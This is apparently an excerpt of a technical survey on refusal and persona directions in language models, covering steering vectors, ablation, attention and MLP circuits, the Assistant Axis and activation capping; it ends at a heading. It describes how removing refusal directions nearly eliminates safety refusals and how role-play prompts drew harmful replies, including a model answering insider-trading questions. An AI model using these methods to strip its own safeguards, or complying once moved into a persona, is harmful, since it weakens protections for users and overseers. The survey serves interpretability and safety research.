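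The directions do differ in how strongly they must be applied to have the same effect. At a strength of 60, the difference-in-means direction for crime raised over-refusal to 100%, while the one for incomplete requests raised it to only 47%. Joad and colleagues describe all the directions as one control knob, which is fair for the trade-off between the two rates but not for the strength required.

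### Different reasons, shared features

The directions differ most in how the model refuses. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, with the direction for personal questions, the model replied that it was an AI and could not act in the world. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said it did not understand. With the general safety direction, it said that stealing was illegal and immoral. The effect was less consistent in Llama, where safety refusals were the most common type (48%) even with the direction for personal questions. But a refusal vector can evidently both add a bias that determines whether the model refuses and carry content about the reason.

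That content might just be the topic of the prompts used to compute the vector. To check, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts to keep their subject but call for a different kind of refusal, and then computed new directions. One rewriting turned safety prompts into requests that exceed a model's abilities. On 50 harmful prompts, steering with the resulting direction raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26. Four of the six rewritings shifted the reasons for refusal toward the intended kind, so the vectors seem to track at least partly why a model refuses and not just what the prompts are about.

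The autoencoder's features may explain why such different directions have similar effects. For each category, the researchers ranked the 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At layer 20 of Gemma, 893 of the top 1,000 features were the same in all 11 categories. The remaining features were more specific, and included ones for requests to draw pictures and predict stock prices. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a core of features, to which each category adds its own style.

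The overlap figure probably overstates the size of this core. A sparse autoencoder activates few features at any one token, so many features may never activate on these prompts and so tie at a difference of zero. If fewer than 1,000 features separate the two groups, tied features fill the rest of each list, and the same ones could fill all 11. The steering results are better evidence, because steering with just ten features per category raised refusal, while random sets of ten had much weaker and less regular effects.

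Some of the shared features also have no single meaning. One responded to requests for malware among the crime prompts and to requests to translate an attached file among the unsupported ones. It may represent something abstract that both kinds of request share, perhaps that the model should decline them. That would make it closer to a regulatory signal than to a description of the input.

### Why refusal is easier to add than to remove

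Joad and colleagues found that removing a safety direction nearly eliminated refusals in most safety categories. In the non-safety categories, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts, though the rate was lower for incomplete requests in two of the models. These remaining refusals suggest that refusals depend on more than one signal.

The geometry explains part of this asymmetry. Adding a vector of length 100 along one direction also adds 50 along any direction with a cosine of 0.5 to it. Removing the first direction from an activation that lies entirely along the second leaves 87% of its length (√(1 − 0.5²)). A large addition therefore shifts the activation along many overlapping directions, while removing one direction leaves the others mostly intact.

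The direction for personal questions must also produce refusals in some way other than through its overlap with the general safety direction. In Gemma, adding 100 along the direction for personal questions adds only 23 along the safety direction, yet it raised over-refusal to 97%. Adding 30 along the safety direction itself raised over-refusal to only 59%.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* examines how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. It defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number t such that control improves with more directions up to t and hardly improves beyond that. Control must work both when the directions are added and when they are removed, and a reply counts as a success only if it is coherent.

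The study tested one, two, three and five directions in two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. A single direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and adding more hardly helped. Even five directions were not enough to control refusals in general, such as those that occur when a system prompt tells the model to decline everything. Removing these directions had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it reduced refusals but made many replies incoherent. The directions for safety refusals did not suppress general refusals either, which fits the refusals that remained in Joad and colleagues' experiment.

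However, the study computed the two sets of directions from different kinds of data. For safety refusals, it compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. For general refusals, it paired each harmless question with a written refusal and a written answer, and read the activations at the end of the reply. By that point the reply already contains the refusal or answer, and the activations may mostly describe the text that has just ended. The general directions may therefore have failed because they were computed at the wrong position, rather than because general refusal is more complex. Computing both sets of directions at the end of the prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

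One direction can be sufficient even if many others would also work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for directions that raise refusal steadily as the dose increases, and that suppress it when removed without changing replies to harmless requests. They found sets of perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N for which every combination

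r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

also controls refusal. In two dimensions, such combinations fill a wedge, and in three they fill a cone with flat sides. The researchers call the general case a concept cone, and they found cones with up to five dimensions. The dimension of a cone measures how many perpendicular directions are available, while steering dimensionality measures how many an experimenter needs. The two results for safety refusals are therefore compatible.

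Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because changing a model's activations along one may cause later layers to change them along another. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence, under which intervening on either direction leaves the signal along the other unchanged in later layers. They found several directions that also meet this condition, which suggests that models have more than one mechanism for refusing.

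They also found that the choice of direction can affect the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. At any given level of over-refusal on XSTest, the directions from their search made models refuse more harmful requests than the difference-in-means directions did. This qualifies the single-knob picture, since Joad and colleagues compared only directions that came from averages or from features chosen by how often they were active. But it doesn't show that the better directions increase gain, because they might only weaken the model's evidence less than ordinary steering vectors do.

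### Recognising harm and refusing a request

A refusal vector might work by making the model represent a request as harmful, or by triggering the refusal that normally follows. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. They collected harmful and harmless requests, including harmful ones the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. They then compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn.

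At the last token of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model accepted. Harmless requests that it refused showed the reverse pattern. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness at the end of the instruction and the coming refusal at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, although adding either one made the model refuse harmless requests.

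To show that the two vectors work differently, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only the answers "Certainly" and "No". For a request to make a cake, models normally answer "No". Adding the harmfulness vector tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector left it at "No". They interpret this as evidence that only the harmfulness vector changes the model's judgement of the request.

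Half of this test is weaker than it looks. When asked about a request to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal vector changed the answer to "No". A refusal vector is unlikely to make a model consider bombs harmless, so it probably pushes towards the word "No" regardless of the question. The unchanged answer about the cake therefore can't show that the model's judgement was unaffected. When a reader of their online summary raised a related concern, Zhao and colleagues replied that the vector may elicit words of refusal rather than a decision to decline. If so, the refusal vector carries some content about what to say, as the wedding vector does.

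The result for the harmfulness vector is stronger, because changing "No" to "Certainly" goes against any push towards refusal words. It has only partly replicated. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that a harmfulness vector reversed 33% of such judgements in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it initially reversed 23%, but it reversed none when the test was repeated with the vector and a random control matched in length.

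Joad and colleagues also compared the four combinations of harm and refusal, and their results fit Zhao and colleagues' account less neatly. Their usual refusal direction runs from answered harmless prompts to refused harmful ones. They also computed the direction from answered to refused prompts separately for harmful and harmless prompts. The harmful version had a cosine of about 0.5 with the usual direction, but the harmless version had a cosine of only 0.1. The two versions should be the same if one signal for refusing is simply added to a separate signal for harm, but their cosine with each other was about 0.3. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly reports that needlessly refused prompts lay among the answered ones along its refusal direction. Over-refusal may therefore depend partly on other signals, or the usual direction may contain a good deal of harm content.

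Other studies also find a gap between detecting harm and acting on it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes safety failures in languages with little training data to models not acting on harm that they do represent. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that a direction trained to classify harm did so well but did not control refusal when amplified, whereas a difference-in-means direction did. *HARC* (2026), a fine-tuning method, aims to repair this gap by tying the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely together.

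Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether refusal depends on a model's broader moral judgement. For three models, the study measured the cosine between the directions for refusing and for disapproving of something. It then swapped part of the activation between matched requests that call for opposite judgements. The "transfer" in the table is the fraction of a full swap's effect that remains when only the part that represents moral content is swapped.

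| Model | Cosine between refusal and judgement | 95th percentile for random directions | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

In OLMo, swapping a single harm direction had about as much effect on refusal as swapping the whole moral part, with a transfer of 0.33. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow perception of harm, while its moral judgements use much more of what the model represents. In Llama, refusal depended on moral content as broadly as moral judgement did. Qwen's result was between the two and inconclusive. GPT-OSS-20B appeared to rely on harm, but the evidence was only correlational.

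The contrast between OLMo and Llama is tentative. The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for the study's overall comparison of refusal and judgement includes zero. OLMo is also a poor model for studying refusal, because it refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests in one of the study's tests. Suppressing refusal gave the contrast some further support, lowering Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60% but leaving OLMo's almost unchanged.

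The cosines are a poor guide to what refusal depends on. Llama has the lowest cosine in the table, yet its refusals and judgements rely on nearly the same moral content. Two outputs can point in perpendicular directions and still depend on the same input. Low cosines are also unsurprising at the token where these models commit to a reply, because the activations there vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, and even random directions often overlap considerably. The cosine also depends on the choice of data. In GPT-OSS, the cosine between harm and refusal was 0.16 when the two were read at different stages, but 0.98 when both were computed at the end of the instruction from overlapping sets of prompts.

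### A fixed direction with a varying signal

Although the refusal direction is fixed, the amount of activation along it depends on the input. Let

m(x) = h(x)·r̂

where h(x) is the stream at the end of prompt x, and r̂ is the refusal direction at length one. The direction is the same for all prompts because later layers read the stream through fixed weights. The amount m(x) varies because earlier layers write more or less along r̂ depending on the text.

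Suppose m is 1 for a harmless request and 5 for a harmful one, and the model tends to refuse when m exceeds 3. Adding 4r̂ raises the values to 5 and 9. The harmless request now has the value a harmful one normally has, and the distance between the two is still 4. Increasing the gain would mean multiplying each value's distance from the threshold. Doubling those distances would give −1 and 7, but a fixed vector can't do this because it adds the same amount to every input.

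Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how individual words affect this signal. In their main experiment, they took 96 prompts and appended either a word associated with harm, such as "bomb", or a neutral word of the same length, such as "garden". They used 24 such pairs of words. For each prompt p and pair w, they subtracted the activation with the neutral word from the activation with the harmful one, and split the difference into four parts:

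D_pw = μ + A_p + B_w + I_pw

Here μ is the change common to all cases, A_p depends on the prompt, B_w depends on the word, and I_pw depends on the combination of prompt and word.

At the end of the prompt in Qwen3.5-4B, the common part accounted for 30% of the squared length of these differences, the prompt for 32% and the word for 15%. For 21 of the 24 words, the average change had a cosine of at least 0.82 with μ. Different harmful words therefore push the activation in nearly the same direction. The prompt's large share suggests that the same word has different effects in different contexts.

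At the word itself, by contrast, 70% to 88% of the difference was specific to the word, and it barely predicted whether the model would refuse. At the end of the prompt, the size of the difference along the common direction had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the change in refusal, even for new prompts and new words. The model apparently converts information about a particular word into a more general signal for refusal. The MLPs in later layers write most of that signal.

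Context also changes which words produce the strongest signal. Zhang and colleagues appended 71,583 words to two sets of harmless prompts, one that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse and one that it almost always answered. The words' rankings by signal strength in the two sets had a correlation of only 0.32. "Bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile in the first set but only at the 70th in the second. The model therefore computes the amount of refusal from the whole prompt rather than adding a fixed amount for each word.

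The refusal signal differs from a massive activation on the content test because its value varies and the variation matters. At the end of the prompt, it correlates more closely with the upcoming response than with the topic, which makes it a plausible regulatory signal. It still carries information, but in a compressed form that includes little of the request's content.

The dose test points to a bias. In all eight models that Zhang and colleagues studied, refusal rose when they added the common direction and fell when they subtracted it, and larger doses had larger effects. Random directions of the same length changed refusal by at most two percentage points. In Qwen3.5-4B, the effect stayed monotonic over a wider range of doses and showed no sign of the inverted U that noradrenaline produces.

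## How the refusal vector travels through attention and MLP layers

A refusal vector could change a model's behaviour by altering how much its attention heads attend to each token. This would be a form of gain control, because it would change how much the model takes from each token. The vector could instead leave the attention weights unchanged and add something to the heads' outputs. The refusal rates in the previous section look like the effect of a bias, which fits the second route better, but we can't determine the route from behaviour alone.

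Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the refusal vector through three chat models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. These models normally answer nearly all harmless requests, but they refused at least 97% of them when the researchers added a difference-in-means refusal vector at every token.

### Finding the connections that matter

Cheng and colleagues used activation patching, which involves running a model twice, copying an activation from one run into the other and observing how the output changes. Researchers usually apply it to two different prompts and a single next token. Cheng and colleagues instead used the same text in both runs, varied only the steering, and repeated the measurement throughout each reply, wherever the steered and unsteered models preferred different next tokens.

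The researchers scored every connection from one component's output to a later component's input. Gemma has 8,790 such connections from the steering layer onwards and Qwen has 195,865, so they estimated the scores from gradients instead of testing each connection separately. They then kept the steered values on the highest-scoring connections and reset all the others. About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the vector's effect on the choice of next token, and the rest recovered almost nothing on their own.

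For Gemma and Llama, they also trained two other kinds of refusal vector by gradient descent. The three kinds had cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, yet their circuits were largely interchangeable. When they compared a smaller circuit from one vector with a larger circuit from another, the larger usually contained at least 90% of the smaller. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others, whereas random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10%.

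This could explain why so many refusal directions have similar effects on behaviour. However, the three vectors were not fully independent, because some of the training text for the learned vectors came from models steered with the difference-in-means vector. The study also covered only refusal, and a vector for formality added at the same layer might use many of the same connections.

### Freezing the attention patterns

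Cheng and colleagues tested the two routes by blocking one part of the vector's effect at a time. For the QK circuit, they ran the unsteered model on the text so far, saved its attention weights and forced the steered model to use them for the next token. They froze the values in the OV circuit in the same way. In two narrower tests, they subtracted the vector just before it entered the value calculation or the MLPs, which removed its direct effect but kept any changes that earlier components had made in response to it.

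The table gives the share of 100 harmless requests that each steered model refused. The last column gives the average loss in steering performance across this test and a second one, which used the vector to reduce refusals.

| Effect blocked | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Average loss, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 98% | – |
| Attention patterns (QK) | 97% | 86% | 93% | 8.83% |
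| All changes to values (OV) | 43% | 1% | 51% | 64.00% |
| Direct effect on values | 65% | 11% | 81% | 47.00% |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 71% | 47% | 38% | 45.17% |

Refusal steering therefore depends little on changing these models' attention patterns. Llama almost stopped refusing without the vector's direct effect on attention values, while Qwen's refusals fell more in the MLP test. These reductions in refusal overlap, so they can't be added to get a total.

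Even when attention is frozen, the vector can still influence it through the text of the reply. Once a steered reply begins with "I cannot", the unsteered model processes those words too, and its attention weights reflect them. But the opening words largely determine whether a reply is a refusal, so this weakens the result only slightly.

The connection scores are consistent with the ablations. In Llama, 58% of possible connections lead to queries, but only 6% of the 1,000 most important ones do. MLPs receive less than 3% of possible connections but 53% of the top 1,000. Queries still matter, since they receive 35% of the connections in Llama's full circuit.

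### What a constant does inside an attention head

Much of this pattern follows from adding the same vector at every token. Let v_u be what a head copies from token u, and suppose for now that steering adds the same v to each of these values. The head's output becomes

Σ_u A_tu(v_u + v) = Σ_u A_tu v_u + v

because the attention weights A_tu sum to one. Take two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 and values of (4, 0) and (0, 4), which give an output of (2.92, 1.08). Adding (1, 2) to both values changes the output to (3.92, 3.08). If the head had attended equally to both tokens, its output would have changed from (2, 2) to (3, 4). The addition is the same wherever the head looks.

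Steering also adds a constant q to every query and a constant k to every key. Leaving out the division by √d, the score for token u becomes

(q_t + q)·(k_u + k) = q_t·k_u + q·k_u + q_t·k + q·k

The last two terms are the same for every token u. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so these terms cancel, and adding a constant to the keys doesn't change the attention weights. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) proves this for the bias terms that some models learn, and argues that a constant in the values matters more than one in the queries. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to steering.

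The term q·k_u doesn't cancel, because it differs between tokens. If it adds 1 to the second token's score in the example, the head's attention changes from 73% and 27% to an even split. Ran-Milo and colleagues showed that a term of this kind produces the attention sinks in GPT-2. So the algebra explains why a constant in the keys has no effect, but not why refusal steering makes so little use of the queries.

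Other steering vectors do work through the queries. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied vectors added only to queries, which can affect a model only by moving its attention. These vectors made answers more truthful, and most of that benefit disappeared when the researchers removed the parts of the vectors that best distinguished one key from another. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 normally received 80% of the attention, but stronger steering more often drew attention away from them. Reasoning and retrieval also got worse, which Luo and colleagues attribute to this shift.

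A vector can therefore steer a model by changing which tokens it attends to, and the small QK loss observed for refusal might not hold for other behaviours. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found something similar for vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. They added a vector just before the last layer of a Qwen model. The vector had little effect when they applied it only to a single head's queries or keys in that layer, and most of its benefit came through the MLP and one head's values. In a Llama model, much of the benefit also bypassed attention, but no single head explained the rest.

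### Why the cancellation is only approximate

RMSNorm divides each token's activation by a different number, so the added vector is no longer the same size at every token when it reaches an attention head. The difference is greatest at attention sinks, whose activations are so long that steering barely changes their direction. In the earlier example, a vector of length 20 accounts for 89% of an ordinary activation's length after normalisation, but only 2% of a sink's.

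A head with 94% of its attention on that sink would receive the vector at an average strength of about 7%, and a head with no attention on the sink would receive it at 89%. The head adds a fixed direction, but the amount depends on how its attention is distributed. Cheng and colleagues include this in their derivation as a coefficient that varies with the input. The key terms also no longer cancel exactly, because the vector shifts an ordinary token's key much more than the sink's.

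Rotary position encoding, which most recent models use, also prevents exact cancellation. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position before comparing them. With R_t for the rotation at position t, the constant in the keys contributes

(R_t q_t)·(R_u k) = q_t·R_(u−t)k

to the score. This follows from an identity for rotations that *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) uses in its proofs. The contribution depends on the distance between the two tokens. In two dimensions, if q_t and k are the same unit vector, it is 1 when the relative rotation is zero, 0 at 90 degrees and −1 at 180 degrees.

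Torop and colleagues leave rotary encoding out of their equations and expect their results to extend to it with minor changes. This holds if the constant is added after the rotation, but a vector in the residual stream is added before it. The derivation for values is unaffected because rotary encoding does not rotate them.

### Words in the value term

Cheng and colleagues call the fixed direction that a head adds its steering value vector:

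svv = (s ⊙ γ)W_OV

Here γ is RMSNorm's learned scale, and W_OV combines the head's value and output matrices. The researchers interpreted these vectors with the logit lens, which compares a vector with the output direction of every token in the vocabulary and lists the closest matches.

The matches for one head in Gemma included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "prevention". One head in Llama matched "forbidden", "prohibited" and "cannot", and several in Qwen matched words for "illegal" and "forbidden" in English and Chinese. The original steering vector was sometimes much harder to interpret. Llama's difference-in-means vector matched "nowhere", "Raymond" and "slang", although the heads converted it into words about prohibition.

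When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal vector to Gemma's activations, the model said that yoga can be dangerous. This is evidence that the vector carries content. The vector points in the same direction on every prompt, so it can't describe the particular request, but it can push the model towards the idea that something is forbidden, which might explain the response about yoga.

The evidence is weaker than the most striking examples suggest. The paper's figures show words that the researchers selected from the top 20 for each head, and the full lists are more mixed. For example, a Llama head that matched "dark" and "devil" also matched "Monkey" and "Helena". Passing random vectors through the same heads would show whether some heads produce words about prohibition from almost any input. The logit lens also leaves out later layers, which may use the vector for something other than producing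 those words.

### Most of the vector is dispensable

The researchers also tested how many of a steering vector's entries matter. They estimated how strongly each entry, per unit of its size, pushed the model towards the steered reply, and set the least useful ones to zero. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of their entries zeroed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. Llama's difference-in-means vector still made the model refuse 96.5% of harmless requests with only about 117 of its 3,072 entries left. With 99.3% of the entries zeroed, the refusal rate fell to 11.5%.

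Removing about half the entries at random also had little effect on refusals. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the signal is spread redundantly over many dimensions, but the explanation may be simpler. A random half of the entries provides roughly half the original push along the vector's direction, which may be enough when the full push makes a model refuse almost everything.

Steering raised Llama's perplexity on ordinary text from 12.0 to 15.8 with the full vector and to 17.9 with 96% of the vector's entries removed, so sparsity did not reduce the harm to the model's other abilities. Sparsity also doesn't help to identify whether the vector carries content or a regulatory signal, since a few entries could hold either.

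### How a constant could become a gain in the MLPs

The MLPs receive about half of the most important connections, but Cheng and colleagues did not examine them closely. Because MLP neurons respond nonlinearly, adding a constant vector could most easily change sensitivity there.

Suppose a neuron's output is max(0, x − 2), where x is the evidence of harm, equal to −2 for a harmless request and 2 for a harmful one. The output is zero for both. If steering adds 4 to the neuron's input, the outputs become 0 and 4, so adding the same constant to both inputs has made the neuron's output depend on the evidence of harm. If steering adds 10, the outputs are 6 and 10, which still differ by 4.

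The refusal rates that Joad and colleagues measured showed no sign of greater overall sensitivity. If steering brings some neurons into their responsive range, other changes must offset the effect. Measuring MLP neurons on requests of graded harmfulness, with and without the vector, would show whether this happens.

### The model's own refusal signal

Steering adds the vector at every token, but in an ordinary prompt the evidence of harm may be concentrated in a few words. Suppose one word has 4 units along the refusal direction and the other tokens have none. Ignoring normalisation, a head that copies this direction unchanged passes on 0.4 units if 10% of its attention is on that word, and 3.6 units if 90% is. With 4 units added at every token, the head would pass on 4 extra units in either case. Attention patterns could therefore be crucial to refusals without steering, even though they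 barely affect steering itself.

Attention must be involved, because an MLP works on one position at a time and the model commits to a reply at a token after the request. Reblitz-Richardson therefore argues that moral content can influence the decision only through the attention heads that write to that token.

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) identified a possible example in Qwen3-8B. One head in the middle of the model attended mainly to the sensitive word in politically sensitive prompts, but to punctuation in matched prompts with the same grammar. Swapping the head's activation between the two kinds of prompt changed the measured preference between replies by only about 1% of the original gap. However, disabling the head reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank tested. Frank calls these later heads amplifiers, but the experiment shows only that they depend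 on the earlier head. To show that they amplify its signal in the sense of gain, an experiment would need to find that their output grows in proportion to that signal.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, found a similar split between attention and MLP layers in four other models. Attention layers made the largest single contributions to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Several of these layers wrote along the refusal direction on harmful prompts, but on harmless ones they either wrote little or nothing along it or wrote against it. The MLPs mostly wrote towards refusal on both kinds of prompt, which Siu and colleagues describe as a "tonic" signal.

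In the refusal equation, attention would then supply the evidence x and the MLPs would supply part of the bias b. Attention's role is better supported than that of the MLPs. An MLP's output can have a constant component along the refusal direction without affecting refusal, if later layers respond only to deviations from that constant. To show that the component acts as a bias, researchers would need to change it and find that the log-odds of refusal shift equally for harmful and harmless requests.

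Freezing attention during the model's own refusals would test the other half. The frozen attention weights would have to come from a similar prompt that the model answers, and Frank's matched prompts could provide them.

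## Persona directions and their effect on other behaviour

A refusal vector targets only the decision whether to answer. A persona direction is meant to represent the kind of character the model is playing, which could affect its tone, its claims about itself and the requests it grants together. That breadth makes persona a natural candidate for a regulatory signal, but a character also has representational content in its traits, opinions and vocabulary.

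### Making a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in July 2025 as an automated form of difference in means. The method needs only a plain-language description of a trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. In each of five pairs of instructions, one tells the model to show the trait and the other tells it to avoid it, for instance to be harsh or to stay polite. The model answers 20 questions under each instruction, which gives 200 replies. The difference in means then uses activations averaged over every token of each reply.

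The average used to compute a persona vector covers whole replies, so it includes activations from after the trait has appeared in the text. Halfway through a rude answer, for example, the activations partly represent the rude words the model has already written. The vector can therefore mix a signal that makes the model rude with a representation of rudeness.

Researchers can monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie along such a vector, or suppress the trait by subtracting the vector while the model writes. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, a method called preventative steering. If the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning shifts the weights less towards it.

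Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted vectors for 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and used a language model to score replies from 0 to 100 for each trait. Steering raised scores most for traits the models rarely showed by default, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. Scores barely changed for traits they already showed, including all nine that concern completing tasks for a user. Zeng and colleagues conclude that persona vectors don't work like sliders, but their results are also compatible with a constant push in log-odds, which would move a score less when it is already near the top of the scale. *PERSONA* (2026) found that trait scores rose steadily with steering strength, apart from ceilings on traits that training already favours, which is also compatible with a constant push.

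Combinations of vectors fit that picture less well. When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at once, both traits in some latent pairs scored over 20 points lower than they did alone. This never happened in the 51 pairs that included a default trait. Normalisation may contribute to the drops, because two long vectors have to share the same fixed length.

At least some persona directions exist well before a developer trains a model to be an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from very early in pretraining still steered the finished chat model.

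### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped characters instead of single traits. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and hive minds. Each model answered 240 questions per role, and a judge model checked how fully it had taken on the role. Averaging the activations separately for full and partial role-play gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

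The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The leading direction was very similar in all three models, with fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 that spans all the roles, the models' default replies lay 0.03 from one end of this direction. On the next nine directions, they were at least 0.27 from either end.

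Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation in default replies minus the average of the fully role-playing vectors. In each model's middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the leading direction.

Steering along the axis changes who the model presents itself as. Qwen normally gave its own name even when told to be a debugger. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Since a very long vector overrides the prompt, the mystical voice is probably content from the far end of the axis, which includes personas such as bards and ghosts.

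Another result points to content. The researchers gave the chat model's role-play replies to the base version of Gemma, which had no assistant training, and repeated the analysis. The base model's leading direction had a cosine of 0.93 with the chat model's. The base model was only reading the replies, so the direction must depend largely on what kind of speaker the text displays. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the Assistant, the models completed "My job is to" more often with supportive, professional work such as therapy or consulting, and less often with a religious purpose.

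### Drift in conversation

Lu and colleagues tested how a model's position on the axis changes by having other language models play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. At each turn, the model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on the current request rather than carrying over from earlier turns. This is less like a lasting mood than the word "drift" suggests, although the user's messages themselves depend on the earlier conversation.

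In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading. Qwen's activations moved out of the range for the Assistant persona, and it answered unethical questions. After the user made several ordinary requests for explanations, the activations returned to that range, and Qwen refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated attempts.

Long sessions can have a more lasting effect. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mainly in how they described themselves and in their register. Some of these drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps. Compacting the earlier conversation did not reliably reset them. Lu and colleagues saw only slight drift in coding, but their conversations were much shorter, and they measured activations instead of behaviour.

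### Capping a signal instead of adding to it

Lu and colleagues also proposed activation capping, which leaves an activation alone unless it falls too far from the Assistant end. With v for the axis at length one and τ for the lowest permitted value, they compute

h' = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

If h·v is above τ, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. If h·v is below τ, the formula raises it to τ. The table compares this with adding a constant and with ablation, for three activations and τ = 5.

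| Amount along the axis | After adding 3 | After ablation | After capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Addition raises the first activation even though it was already high, and leaves the third too low. Capping makes the largest change to the activation furthest below the floor. It also removes any difference between activations below the floor, so the second and third end with the same value.

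The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. To be useful, capping had to cover several adjacent layers (8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama).

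A 60% cut from those starting rates would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of replies harmful. The researchers chose the layers and the floor by comparing many settings on these tests, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. They then replayed conversations in which the uncapped models had encouraged simulated users in distress to withdraw from other people. The capped models suggested seeking contact instead. These are individual cases, but they suggest that the effect extends beyond the prompts used for tuning.

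Capping resembles keeping a neuromodulator within its working range. A fixed steering vector adds the same amount whatever the model's state, much like a fixed dose of clonidine, which helped a distractible monkey but might have made a focused one drowsy. Capping avoids this problem by measuring the state first. A working range also has an upper limit, but Lu and colleagues imposed only a lower one. The inverted U for noradrenaline would predict that a model can be too far towards the Assistant end, but their results do not show this.

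The floor was close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies, so capping probably also changes many replies that need no correction. The problem is larger outside English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two independent extractions agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. Correcting for this noise would raise the Swahili cosine only to about 0.41.

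In all 30 other languages, the model's average default state lay below the floor set from English. A cap calibrated on English would therefore alter ordinary replies in all of these languages, especially those with little training data. Yoo and colleagues did not measure the effect on the replies. When they steered away from the Assistant, using a language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points, so the difference in direction seems to matter less than the cosines suggest.

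The axis does not control everything that shifts along with it. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned models on different descriptions of AI users, and all the resulting models moved away from the Assistant end. Capping limited that movement, but the models still endorsed the world their training had described, so what they had learned about that world evidently did not depend on their position on the axis.

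### Does a compliant persona gate refusal?

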